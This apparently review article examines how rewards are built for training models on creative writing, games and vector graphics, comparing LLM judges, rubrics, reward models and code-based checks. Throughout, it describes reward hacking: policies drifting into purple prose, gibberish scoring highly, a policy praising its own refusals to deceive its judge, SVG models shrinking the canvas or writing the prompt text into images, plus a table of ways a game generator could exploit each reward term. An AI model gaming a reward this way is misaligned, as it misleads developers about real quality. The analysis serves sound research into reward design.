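Training a small model with a carefully designed judge can improve its writing enough for readers to notice in a blind test. The best evidence comes from POLARIS, a method for training models to write long stories, but only two readers evaluated the results, on 20 prompts. Its training run was also far shorter than the one in which Liu and colleagues' policy learned to praise its own refusals. Three other studies report gains that people confirmed, but they give less detail about those people or used much simpler writing.

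### A rubric that subtracts points for faults

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. They took 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words from 100 anthologies they had bought. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt to match each story and was also the judge during training. One run took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

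The judge scores six strengths, such as plot, character and voice, which are worth up to 100 points in total. It then scores ten faults, such as generic language, contradictions and predictability, which can cost up to 151 points. It can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the list leaves out:

score = strengths − faults + bonus − penalty

The medical rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues tested gave little weight to faults. Here, a policy that adds more material risks losing more points than it gains.

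The rubric describes several score levels, called anchors, for each strength and fault. For voice, 0 to 4 points means a flat style that could belong to almost any writer, and 13 to 15 means a memorable one. The prompt also instructs the judge to keep "competent but generic" work in the low-to-middle range. These instructions are meant to prevent the problem Tutone and colleagues found, where the judge gave nearly every story full marks. Anchors may also help judges agree more closely. The intraclass correlation between three judges was 0.64 with a rubric that only named its criteria and 0.81 with an earlier version of the POLARIS rubric. The two rubrics differ in other ways too, so the anchors may not explain the whole improvement.

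The judge must support each score with one or two exact quotes from the story, each at most 12 words long, and explain why the score isn't higher or lower. If it deducts points for a fault, it has to quote an example. Quoting makes it harder to penalise a story for a fault it doesn't have, or to reward something the story only implies. It can't prevent errors of taste, because a judge can quote an overwritten sentence as evidence of a distinctive voice.

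The policy exploited that weakness during development. Models trained to increase the strengths consistently wrote purple prose, so the researchers added overwrought language to the list of faults. This seems to have contained the problem without solving it. On a separate rubric that scores purple prose out of 20, where higher is worse, GPT-5.4 gave the finished model 14.5, compared with 15.5 before training and 6.8 for GPT-5.4's own stories.

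### Penalties that don't depend on the judge

Code handles the faults that are easy to count. After dividing the judge's score by its maximum of 108 to get a quality value, the researchers calculate:

reward = (quality × gate − penalties) × length factor

The penalties cover repetition, the wrong length and blank output. The repetition penalty counts repeated four-word sequences and duplicate lines, which a policy might otherwise use to fill a long story. When LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that another team trained to write very long texts, wrote stories for the POLARIS test prompts, 58% of the non-blank lines duplicated earlier lines.

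For a request of 3,000 words, a story of 2,550 to 3,750 words receives no length penalty. If the story is under 510 words, the gate removes all credit for quality. The gate also removes this credit for any output under 150 words and for severe repetition, so a policy can't earn points by writing only a beautiful opening.

During training, short stories received inflated scores because the judge deducts points for faults it can quote, and a short story has fewer sentences in which to find them. The length factor corrects for this. It is the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the target length, with a minimum of 0.15, so a story a quarter as long as requested keeps only half of its reward.

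The length factor also shrinks penalties, which creates a small loophole. Under the published formula, an empty output gets −0.27, while a full-length story with a raw score of −60 gets −0.56. This probably mattered little for POLARIS, because the untrained model's stories averaged 35 at the lengths used in training. But a weaker model could learn to output nothing instead of a bad story.

### A human story in every group

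As training continues, a policy's stories may get increasingly similar scores, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore put one human-written story from the anthologies into each group with five stories by the policy. The judge and the code score all six in the same way, but the mean and standard deviation come only from the policy's stories:

advantage of the human story = α × (its reward − policy mean) / policy standard deviation

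The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps, so that the human stories don't dominate the start of training. If the policy's stories get rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54, and the human story gets 0.64, the policy's best story has an advantage of 1.6 and the human story has one of 3.8. Training therefore pushes the policy towards a better story than any it wrote.

This only works while the judge prefers the human story. If the policy's stories score higher on average, the human story's advantage becomes negative and training pushes the policy away from it. That could happen with a strong policy, since GPT-5.4 scored its own stories 72.4 on average on the rubric and the human stories 68.7.

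Most of the measured improvement came from the reward. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the average score on 180 new prompts rose from 18.5 to 49.7 after training without human stories, and to 52.1 with them. The human stories made more difference when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, with scores of 37.7 without them and 44.1 with them. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

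Training the model to imitate the same human stories failed badly, with an average score of −60.6. Yet under the official formula of EQ-Bench Longform, a benchmark for long stories, this model scored 41.9, compared with 32.2 for the untrained model. Its prose was dull but contained few forced metaphors, and the formula heavily weights the absence of that fault. The researchers switched to equal weights, which reduced the score to 26.0.

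### What two blind readers found

The researchers used different models as judges after training to check that the policy hadn't merely learned Gemini 3 Flash's preferences. The table compares POLARIS-9B with the model it started from and with a larger model from the same series. Higher scores are better, and the last two rows measure the quality of general long-form writing.

| Judge and benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | POLARIS-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
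|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, POLARIS rubric | 18.5 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.4, EQ-Bench Longform (equal weights) | 42.6 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, LongBench-Write | 75.1 | 90.2 | 85.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, LongBench-Write | 60.2 | 75.0 | 67.4 |

Two freelancers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing then rated the three models' responses to 20 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each response. The researchers had hired them through Upwork, choosing them from four candidates after a practice round. The researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties, counting a tie as half a win.

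POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of its comparisons with the untrained model (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%) and 51.2% of those with the 27-billion-parameter model (41% to 61%). The readers confirmed that training had improved the model. All three LLM judges had concluded that it had overtaken the larger model, but the readers did not confirm this. The second interval is wide enough to allow for a modest lead.

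The confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not of readers, and the readers often disagreed, with ratings that differed by an average of 1.13 points. One reader gave a ghost story 4 and praised its creativity, while the other gave it 1 and wrote, "Just bizarre. Not scary. Not a ghost story." The automatic score for that story was 83 out of 100, with full marks for coherence. Both readers also complained elsewhere about confusing details and overloaded language, which fits the high scores for purple prose.

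The test also provides limited evidence about fiction, because only eight of the 20 prompts came from a creative-writing benchmark. The other 12 came from LongBench-Write, which includes tasks such as explaining the background to a research project on supermarket software. The readers didn't rate any responses to the 180 prompts used to test story length, so the claim that quality holds up in stories of up to 12,000 words rests on LLM judges.

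The model doesn't seem to have improved by memorising the anthologies. When the researchers gave it 500 of the prompts, it never reproduced 20 consecutive tokens of the original story. It could reproduce long passages of some stories, but only when the researchers also supplied the story's opening and the planning notes used in training.

### Comparing a policy's outputs with one another

Pairwise judging in GRPO usually takes many comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of them by picking one of the policy's own outputs at random and comparing the rest of the group with it. An output that beats this reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. For a group of 16, this takes about 16 judgements, while comparing every pair would take 120.

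This reference improves along with the policy, whereas a fixed one would soon become too easy to beat. The researchers also discard a group if at least 13 of the 16 outputs get the same verdict. Without that rule, nearly everything else in the group would earn a reward for beating an unusually bad reference. Unlike GRPO, the method doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so it can't magnify small differences that way. However, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one, so noise in close comparisons still affects the policy.

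The Alibaba researchers trained Qwen3-32B-Base on Chinese writing tasks in this way and called the result Writing-Zero. For comparison, they trained the same base model using GRPO and a conventional reward model that gives each text one score. This second model began to write gibberish, but it still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public benchmark with an LLM judge. That was the highest score in the study. Writing-Zero scored 8.29.

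Writing-Zero scored 3.84 on the researchers' own test, compared with 2.83 for the other policy. It also wrote less about how well it had met the request, and these self-justifications had an average length of 58, compared with 417. But a reward model gave the test scores, so no reader confirmed Writing-Zero's lead. The company had trained that model on people's preferences among earlier responses to the same test requests.

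Training with the pairwise judge produced the better policy, even though the judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model. On pairs of creative and cultural texts, it matched people's preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that a judge's test score doesn't predict what happens in training. It doesn't show that pairwise judging prevents reward hacking, because the researchers changed the training algorithm along with the judge.

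People did evaluate Writing-R1, which the researchers trained with the same method, starting from a model already trained on writing examples. In 166 comparisons, they preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and called the rest equal. Against a version trained with the conventional reward model, they preferred Writing-R1 28 times and the other version 18 times, with 120 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The results are therefore convincing evidence that training improved the model, but not that pairwise judging works better than the conventional reward model. The paper's main text doesn't report how many people took part or whether they knew which model was which.

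### A reward model that learned from screenwriters

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Alibaba, tried to improve the judge itself. The team collected professional screenwriters' choices of the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters hadn't explained their choices, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair twice, once in each order. They kept about 1,400 pairs for which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters both times, and trained a reward model to write similar analyses before choosing. They then used GRPO to reward the model for correct choices on the remaining pairs. They also added pairs on which several language models agreed in both orders.

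On 500 test pairs, the largest version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size. All four scores are probably higher than they would be in training, because the researchers designed the stories in each pair to differ in qualities such as pacing or dialogue. Two stories by the same policy would usually be harder to tell apart.

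These results suggest that reasoning helps a reward model, but it lowered accuracy for the LitBench reward models. The training data may matter more than the reasoning, and the paper is unclear about where that data came from. The main text describes labels from screenwriters, but an appendix attributes the preference data to language models such as Gemini and Claude. If most of the labels came from those models, the reward model may have learned the models' preferences along with the screenwriters'.

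Li and colleagues then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from an outline, borrowing the random reference from Writing-Zero. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model 72.4% of the time and the original model 17.5% of the time. They also preferred the trained model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59.1% to 25.4%.

The researchers also trained a version with the same method but the conventional reward model, and people preferred the version trained with the new reward model 62.7% of the time. This comparison isolates the effect of the judge better than any in the POLARIS or Writing-Zero studies. The reward model that agreed with screenwriters more often seems to have produced better stories. As with Writing-R1, the main text doesn't include the number of annotators or whether they were blinded.

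### A judge with only two scores

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu et al., 2025) compared an LLM judge with a trained reward model on a much simpler task, writing Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year or buying a car. The judge scored each greeting 1 if it was good enough and 0 if it wasn't. To improve the judge's prompt, one model wrote bad greetings that looked good, the judge tried to catch them, and another model analysed the judge's mistakes.

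The reward model instead learned from 7,896 pairs of greetings. A group of language models chose the better greeting in each pair after one model argued for a greeting's strengths and another for its weaknesses. The researchers then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows the share of each model's greetings that human raters found good enough. "Fine-tuned" means the model had first learned from example greetings.

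| Model | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the LLM judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Trained with the LLM judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge is better than the reward model, but its lead is tiny. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each figure is based on 500 greetings. If so, the difference on common occasions is two greetings. Among the models fine-tuned first, the reward model did slightly better. The judge's clearer advantage is that it worked without fine-tuning, while training with the reward model alone did not converge.

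The judge's scores stayed close to people's. It accepted 96.6% of the best model's greetings for common occasions, and people accepted 95.0%. Pass/fail scoring may offer some protection against reward hacking, because a policy earns no extra reward for making an acceptable greeting more extravagant. It also leaves less to learn from as the policy improves. If each greeting has a 95% chance of passing, all eight greetings in a group will pass about 66% of the time, and those groups give GRPO nothing to learn from because every score is the same.

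The human raters, trained interns and full-time employees, scored five qualities from 1 to 3 and accepted a greeting if its weighted average was at least 2. Creativity counted for 30% of that average, so a greeting with the lowest score for creativity and the highest for everything else would average 2.4 and pass. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of creativity.

### Few readers and a short run

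When another LLM measures a gain, the gain could come from preferences it shares with the training judge, or from a trick that works on both. WritingBench's top score for gibberish and Liu and colleagues' refusals are extreme cases. Blind readers are a stronger test because a trick that works on language models may not work on people. Of these four studies, POLARIS gives the fullest account of its readers, who came from outside the research team. But two people can't represent readers in general, and a larger group might have shown a clear preference for either POLARIS-9B or the 27-billion-parameter model.

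POLARIS also optimized less against its judge than some experiments that ended in reward hacking. It trained for 160 steps, with eight groups of five policy stories at each step, for a total of 6,400 stories. Liu and colleagues' policies produced more than 1.2 million outputs, and their scores began their sharp, misleading rise only after 700 steps or more. The POLARIS policy was therefore far less likely to produce a rare kind of text that its judge overrates. The sudden change in *When the Judge Gets Played* also came later than POLARIS's whole run, at around step 400.

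The number of steps isn't an exact measure of pressure, because the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and learning rates. Reward hacking can also start early, as the purple prose and the inflated scores for short stories did in POLARIS. The researchers caught both problems and changed the reward. Scores on their validation prompts were still rising when training stopped, which they take as a sign that longer training would help. But scores would also rise if the policy had just started to exploit the judge, because the training judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also produced the validation scores.

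To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to train the models further and ask readers to rate stories from several points in training in a blind test. The human evaluations in these four studies cover finished models.

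## How is a reward built from programmatic signals?

A developer builds a reward from programmatic signals by using code to measure several properties of a work, taking a weighted sum of the measurements, and lowering the total if the work fails a basic test. CreativeGame, which generates browser games, uses this kind of reward. Its designers wanted to rely less on an LLM judge's opinion, but most of the reward still depends on how language models describe each game, and players haven't yet rated the results. Two other systems offer better evidence. One has programs of different skill levels play each game, and the other renders drawings from code and compares them with the originals.

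### Complaints about LLM scores

*CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for not using an LLM judge's score as the main reward. First, GPT-class models default to 7 out of 10 regardless of the game. Second, a rise from 7 to 8 can't be distinguished from noise. Third, a system that optimises for the judge's score will produce games that sound creative but contain no new mechanics.

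A mechanic is a rule that shapes play, such as a double jump or a limit on ammunition. Ma and colleagues define it as a stable change to at least one of six things: what players can do, what happens as a result, what they can observe, what feedback they get, what resources they have, and how they progress towards a goal. Turning a game's spaceships into dragons changes none of these, so it counts as cosmetic, and the result is often called a reskin.

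CreativeGame reports no measurements to support the three complaints, but research on stories and jokes has found similar problems, including a judge that gave nearly every story full marks. CreativeGame's judge gave the finished games an average of about 7.0 for creativity. That fits the first complaint, although the average doesn't show how much the scores varied between games.

### From a plan to a tested game

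CreativeGame doesn't train a model. It prompts existing ones, including Kimi and GPT models, to play different roles:

1. A planner looks up mechanics in an archive of 774 and writes a plan of which ones to keep, add, remove or combine.
2. Other prompts write the game in four stages: a skeleton, the features, the visuals and a final refinement.
3. A tester, which is ordinary code, checks the game. If it finds errors, a model tries to repair them and the tester runs again.
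4. An evaluator model scores the game from 1 to 10 and lists the mechanics it finds, and Python code calculates the reward.
5. Another model writes down what worked, and the system stores this in memory.

The system can refine the game twice more before it saves a version. A user can then ask for a new version based on the saved one, and the resulting family of versions is called a lineage.

The reward changes the value of items in the lineage's memory:

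new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × reward

If an item has a value of 0.2 and the next game earns a reward of 1, the item's value rises to 0.44, and later versions are more likely to use the item. This process puts much less optimization pressure on the reward than GRPO would, because the models' weights never change and a lineage has at most four versions. Even if CreativeGame showed no reward hacking, a policy trained on the same formula might still learn to exploit its flaws.

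### The formula and its gates

The reward, which Ma and colleagues call CreativeProxyReward, has seven terms:

reward = 0.20 × mechanic realisation + 0.25 × structural mechanic change + 0.20 × relative mechanic novelty + 0.15 × LLM creativity + 0.10 × runtime playability − 0.15 × cosmetic-only penalty − 0.10 × regression penalty

- Mechanic realisation is how far the finished game contains the planned mechanics.
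- Structural mechanic change combines the mechanics added, modified and removed with an overall score for structural change.
- Relative mechanic novelty compares the game's mechanics with the archive.
- LLM creativity is the evaluator's score, converted by the formula (score − 3) / 7 and kept between 0 and 1. A score of 7 becomes 0.57.
- Runtime playability is the tester's score. In the basic test, each error costs 0.20 and each warning 0.05.
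- The cosmetic-only penalty applies when the structure has hardly changed.
- The regression penalty applies when the code lacks something essential, such as a drawing area, a game loop or a way to handle input.

The paper gives a range for only some of the terms. If all the terms run from 0 to 1, the sum runs from −0.25 to 0.90.

Two gates can then reduce the reward. One multiplies it by 0.25 if playability sanity, a value the paper never defines, is below 0.6. The other multiplies it by 0.5 if the game fails the runtime test. The reward for a game that fails both is unclear, because the equation presents the gates as alternatives, which would leave a quarter of the reward, while a figure caption describes them as multiplicative, which would leave an eighth. Ma and colleagues call the runtime gate "hard" and the other "soft", even though the soft gate removes more of the reward.

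### When a crashed game beats a working one

The next table applies the formula to three invented games. The first is a reskin that works, and the second has a new mechanic and also works. The third is the same as the second, except that it crashes and scores zero for playability. None has a regression penalty.

| Term | Reskin | New mechanic | New mechanic, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic realisation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
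| Structural mechanic change | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Relative mechanic novelty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLM creativity | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Runtime playability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosmetic-only penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After the runtime gate | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The reward ranks the two working games as intended. The game with the new mechanic gets three times the reward of the reskin, even though the LLM judge rates the reskin higher.

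However, the crashed game also gets a higher reward than the reskin, even though people can play the reskin. The gap may be larger in practice, because a single error in the basic test takes only 0.20 off the tester's score, so a game with one fatal error would have a sum of 0.58 and a reward of 0.29. If the playability-sanity gate applies too, the crashed game's reward falls from 0.25 to 0.13 or 0.06, depending on how the gates combine, which is below the reskin's. The order therefore depends on a value that the paper doesn't define.

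This order affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that a generator can make a safe reskin for 0.19 or attempt the new mechanic, which works with probability p. The attempt earns this much on average:

expected reward = 0.60p + 0.25(1 − p)

This is more than 0.19 even if the new mechanic never works (p = 0), so the generator should always attempt it. If the gate removed the whole reward, attempting it would be worthwhile only when p was above about 0.32.

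CreativeGame's lenient gate is defensible because the reward determines which ideas the system remembers, and a good mechanic in a broken game may work in the next version. A gate of zero would also give every broken game the same reward, so a weak generator whose games all crash would get no signal about which ones were closer to working.

In GRPO, the same ranking could do more damage. If a group contains two crashed games at 0.25 and two reskins at 0.19, the crashed games get an advantage of +1 and the reskins get −1, even though their scores differ by only 0.06. The policy would then learn to write games that crash. Adding a working game with a new mechanic would help by raising the group's mean enough to give the crashed games a negative advantage.

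Multiplying by a gate also raises a negative sum when it should lower it. A dull game with several errors might have a sum of −0.12, which the runtime gate would raise to −0.06. The length factor in POLARIS had the same fault. A developer can avoid it by keeping the sum above zero before applying a gate, or by subtracting a fixed amount for failure instead of multiplying.

### How much of the reward comes from code?

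Python calculates the dominant signals partly from descriptions written by language models, although Ma and colleagues describe these signals as deterministic Python measurements. According to their project page, the planner model lists the planned mechanics and the evaluator model extracts the mechanics that the game contains. The system still tracks changes between versions partly by matching text patterns, which its developers are replacing with extraction by a language model.

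The three mechanic terms and the LLM creativity term make up 0.80 of the 0.90 total positive weight. Only runtime playability and the regression penalty seem to come from the code alone. If the evaluator mistakenly lists a mechanic that the game only mentions in a comment, the error could raise all three mechanic terms: realisation, structural change and novelty. These have a combined weight of 0.65, so a factual mistake by the model can affect the reward more than its opinion about creativity.

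This still has one advantage over a single creativity score. Whether a game has a double jump is a narrower question than how creative the game is, and a developer can check the answer by playing. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges make mistakes on narrow questions too.

Ma and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights, and they list a test of the reward's components as future work. A term's influence on the ranking depends on how much the term varies as well as on its weight. Suppose structural change has a standard deviation of 0.1 across a set of games, and the evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of one point. A change of one standard deviation would then move the reward by 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for structural change and by 0.15 / 7 ≈ 0.021 for LLM creativity, so the two terms would have almost equal influence despite their different weights.

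A generator could raise each part of the reward without making a better game. These are possible exploits, not ones that Ma and colleagues report:

| Term | How a generator could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Mechanic realisation | Plan only mechanics that are easy to build |
| Structural mechanic change | Replace minor rules that hardly affect play |
| Relative mechanic novelty | Give a familiar mechanic an unusual description |
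| LLM creativity | Add comments and on-screen text that make the game sound inventive |
| Runtime playability | Include the code that the tester looks for but leave out any real play |
| Cosmetic-only penalty | Add one trivial rule to a reskin |
| Regression penalty | Accept key presses but ignore them |

The runtime test has two parts. The first always runs, and it reads the code without executing it. In under 10 milliseconds, it checks, for example, that the brackets match, that the program calls its game loop, and that something responds to input. The second part opens the game in a browser, waits for an image, sends some basic inputs and collects error messages. This part is optional, and the system relies on the first part when no browser is available. Ma and colleagues claim that the test "cannot be gamed by LLM optimization because it executes the actual code", but only the second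 part executes the code.

Even the browser test only requires that an image appears and no errors occur, so a program that draws a grey rectangle would pass. A broken game could also pass if it catches its own errors before the browser reports them.

### Rewards that fell as the games developed

The evidence that CreativeGame works consists of system statistics and four case studies, with no comparison to a simpler system and no human evaluation. The developers had saved 88 games in 71 lineages, 62 of which contained only one game. Only 17 games were therefore revisions of an earlier one, which is little evidence for a system designed to improve games over several versions. More than 98% of generation runs finished successfully, but this figure does not measure the quality of the games.

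The case studies describe changes to the rules. One lineage started from *Plants vs. Zombies*, in which players place plants in lanes to stop attackers. In the first version, energy generators could block the player's own shots. By the third, the generators stored the blocked shots and released them later as a stronger attack, which gave players a reason to block their own shots. A lineage based on *Flappy Bird* began with gates that moved to a rhythm. In later versions, flying cleanly through one gate changed the gates ahead.

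Ma and colleagues consider these reinterpretations the most interesting changes, but their reward was higher for the first versions. According to the project page, first-round rewards were consistently 1.00. By the third and fourth rounds, they had fallen to between 0.55 and 0.80 in three of the four lineages, while the LLM judge's scores for creativity and functionality stayed at 8.

The page attributes the decline to the formula. A version that develops existing mechanics adds few new ones, so it earns little for structural change. The system adds successful mechanics to its archive, so later versions must differ from their own predecessors to score well on novelty. Rounds that deliberately improve the visuals can also trigger the cosmetic-only penalty, even when the new visuals matter to the game. To correct this, Ma and colleagues propose measuring novelty relative to each lineage and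 rewarding mechanics that work closely together.

The project page also includes a step missing from the paper's formula:

final reward = 2 × weighted sum − 0.3

A weighted sum of 0.65 gives a reward of 1.00. The memory rule uses rewards between −1 and 1, so the system presumably caps higher rewards at 1. If it does, every game with a sum of at least 0.65 gets the same reward, and the constant 1.00 in the first round is another case of saturation.

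The extra step doesn't remove the problem with crashed games. The reskin's reward becomes 0.08. The crashed game's reward becomes 0.20 if the gate comes before this step and 0.35 if the gate comes after it.

### What code can test in a game

Games suit executable checks because they have rules that code can run and results that code can read. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a system for training game-playing programs, a language model writes each game to a standard template with the same eight possible actions. The program can read the score at every step and whether a finished game ended in a win, a loss or an exit. One program can therefore try every game without special instructions.

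*ScriptDoctor* (2025) restricts generation further, to PuzzleScript, a small language for puzzle games. The games are short, a search program can try to solve them, and the researchers know roughly which PuzzleScript games have been published, so they can check for copying more easily. According to the paper, games in general still need human evaluation because no program can play and test all of them.

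Running a game also doesn't guarantee that a fault will show. *OpenGame* (Jiang, Hu et al., 2026) describes failures that produce no warning or crash. In a match-three puzzle, for example, the stored state of the board may no longer follow the rules while the screen looks normal. The paper's system scored 76.8 out of 100 for following the requested design in platform games but only 52.6 in puzzle and menu-based games, where these failures are more common. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, judged whether the games followed the design.

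Developers can check for silent faults with unit tests, which run a small piece of code and compare the result with the correct one. Jiang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write parts of games, such as collision detection, and rewarded it for code that ran and passed unit tests. In complete games, this stage of training raised the score for building and running from 63.5 to 63.9, the visual score from 55.7 to 57.0, and the score for following the design from 52.5 to 54.1.

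These gains are small, and two of the three scores rely on the vision-language model. The tests may have had little effect because a game can fail as a whole even when its parts work. *Fly, Fail, Fix* (2025) makes this point about an earlier system, FactorSim, whose games passed specific unit tests but weren't guaranteed to be playable by people.

Newer benchmarks check a game's rules as it runs. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) cites GameLogicBench, which tests the game's state at individual ticks, the small time steps in which it updates. Such a test could confirm that a player loses exactly one life after touching an enemy. It would catch many silent faults, but someone has to know the correct rule in advance, which is harder when the rule is the creative part of the game.

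### Testing whether a game rewards skill

CreativeGame defines a valid game partly by whether it is learnable, meaning that a sensible strategy can do better than random play, but no term in its reward tests this directly. *Mortar* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward around this idea. Its system uses GPT-4o-mini to write new mechanics, builds complete games from them, and has five programs play each game. Three choose moves by simulating what might follow (Monte Carlo tree search), with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 iterations. The fourth moves at random, and the fifth does nothing.

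In a game that rewards skill, the programs should finish in that order. The system uses Kendall's tau to compare this expected order with their actual win rates. The five programs form ten pairs, so if only the random and inactive programs swap places, nine pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, and tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. A grey rectangle would earn nothing, because all five programs would tie.

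A mechanic then gets credit for how much it raises tau in the games that include it. When Nasir and colleagues replaced their method of choosing combinations of mechanics with random selection, the average credit per mechanic fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The drop shows that the search raised its own score efficiently, but not that it produced better games. Only about 17% of the games it generated worked.

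They also asked ten people to compare three pairs of the games and choose which game in each pair was more interesting, more novel, more frustrating, more fun and easier to understand. The human score in the table is the number of votes for the four good qualities minus the number of votes for frustration.

| Pair | Tau | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| HuntBreakout / TreasureHunt | 0.5 / 0.4 | 22 / 3 |
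| AllyCraft / CrystalCavernsCommander | 0.8 / 0.3 | 17 / 6 |
| MagneticProwess / HeroHunt | 0.6 / 0.3 | 10 / 16 |

Tau matched the human scores on which game was better in two of the three pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well half the time, so this is very weak evidence that tau is valid. The size of the difference in tau wasn't informative either, since the pair with the smallest difference in tau had the largest difference in human scores. In the third pair, players were almost evenly split on which game was more fun, and the main difference was that more of them found MagneticProwess frustrating.

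Even so, this signal is harder to exploit than a check that a game starts, because good and bad play have to lead to different results. A generator could still exploit it by producing a tedious maze, where a program that searches further ahead would reliably win but people would give up. Tau also doesn't measure novelty, so chess would score well however many times the system produced it.

### Drawings that exploit the renderer

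*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger training experiment with vector graphics, which are pictures stored as code. A model looks at an image and writes SVG code to reproduce it, and a renderer turns that code into a picture. The reward is a weighted sum of several measures of similarity to the original image and a term that favors short code. The model was trained with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

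Training used 2,048 drawings per step for 500 steps, or about a million in total. That is close to the number of outputs in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the policy learned to deceive its judge. Here, the drawings also improved on measures outside the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, fell from 16.58 to 9.74 on difficult test images. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as simple icons, some measures improved and others got worse.

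The reward needed several repairs before it worked this well. The researchers describe three ways in which models exploited it:

- The renderer originally took the picture's size from the model's own code. The model learned to declare a tiny picture, and the system shrank the original to match, so most of the differences disappeared. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the original's size.
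- The term for short code gave full marks to anything up to half the length of the reference code. Drawings got shorter and shorter until training collapsed. Giving the term a low weight at first and raising it gradually prevented this.
- When the model had to draw from a written description, it sometimes wrote the description inside the picture. This earned a high score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The researchers removed text from the drawings before scoring them and added a vision-language model as a judge.

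The first exploit is relevant to Ma and colleagues' claim about the runtime test. Although the system executed the actual code every time, the model could still raise its reward because it controlled one of the test's settings. In the second, the formula itself gave full marks to code that was far too short. In both cases, the researchers could identify the exact fault and change a rule, whereas Liu and colleagues found no such fix for their judge.

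The repaired reward worked best when the model had an image to copy, because the code could compare the drawing with that image. A written description has no single correct drawing, and Rodriguez and colleagues found CLIP a poor guide because it had learned mainly from natural images rather than pictures made of simple shapes. They switched to asking a vision-language model whether the drawing resembled the description. For drawings made from photo captions, a larger model from the same family rated accuracy at 2.74 out of 5 before training and 3.65 after. However, the two models may share preferences that people don't have.

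## Do computed measures of text track creativity?

Computed measures of text have little relation to readers' opinions of creativity. A developer can run a game or render a drawing, but a story can't be executed, so code can only measure its wording, sentence patterns and similarity to other texts. These measurements take little compute, and most give the same result every time. They are better for catching copied or repetitive writing than for rewarding originality.

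### Five ways to measure one passage

Tutone and colleagues applied five kinds of measure to the 200 stories that they also gave to readers and an LLM judge. An invented passage of 21 words shows how each one works:

> My grandfather sold his shadow in April. By June the dog had stopped recognising him. He said the money was good.

The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording already exists on the web. A program looks up the text's word sequences in a large reference collection. For each length L, it calculates the share of words that don't belong to any matching sequence of L or more words. This share is called U(L), and the index adds up the shares for a range of lengths:

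Creativity Index = U(5) + U(6) + … + U(12)

Suppose the collection contains "he said the money was good" but no other sequence of five or more words from the passage. Six of the 21 words then match, so U(5) and U(6) are both 15/21, or 0.71. The other six shares are 1, so the total is 7.43 out of 8. The passage loses points only for its last sentence, although the joke depends on that sentence being ordinary. If the grandfather had sold his bicycle instead, the score would be the same, as long as the new sentence wasn't on the web either.

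Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict, depends on the probability p that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Suppose each word of the passage is one token, and the model gives "shadow" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and every other word 1 in 10. The perplexity is 13.9, compared with 10 if "shadow" had been as predictable as the rest. The whole story depends on that word, but the word has only a modest effect on perplexity, which is an average. An equally unlikely spelling mistake would have the same effect.

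Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD, measures variety of vocabulary. In the version that Tutone and colleagues used, it divides the number of different words in a text by the number expected if someone drew the same number of words at random from a vocabulary of V words:

EAD = distinct words / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C))

C is the length of the text. The passage has 21 words, 20 of them distinct because "the" occurs twice, so its EAD is 0.95 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Reversing the order of the words would not change the score. The adjustment should prevent long texts from scoring lower just because common words recur in them, but it does little for short stories. With the same vocabulary, the expected number of distinct words in a 500-word text is 497.5, and dividing by that gives almost the same result as dividing by 500.

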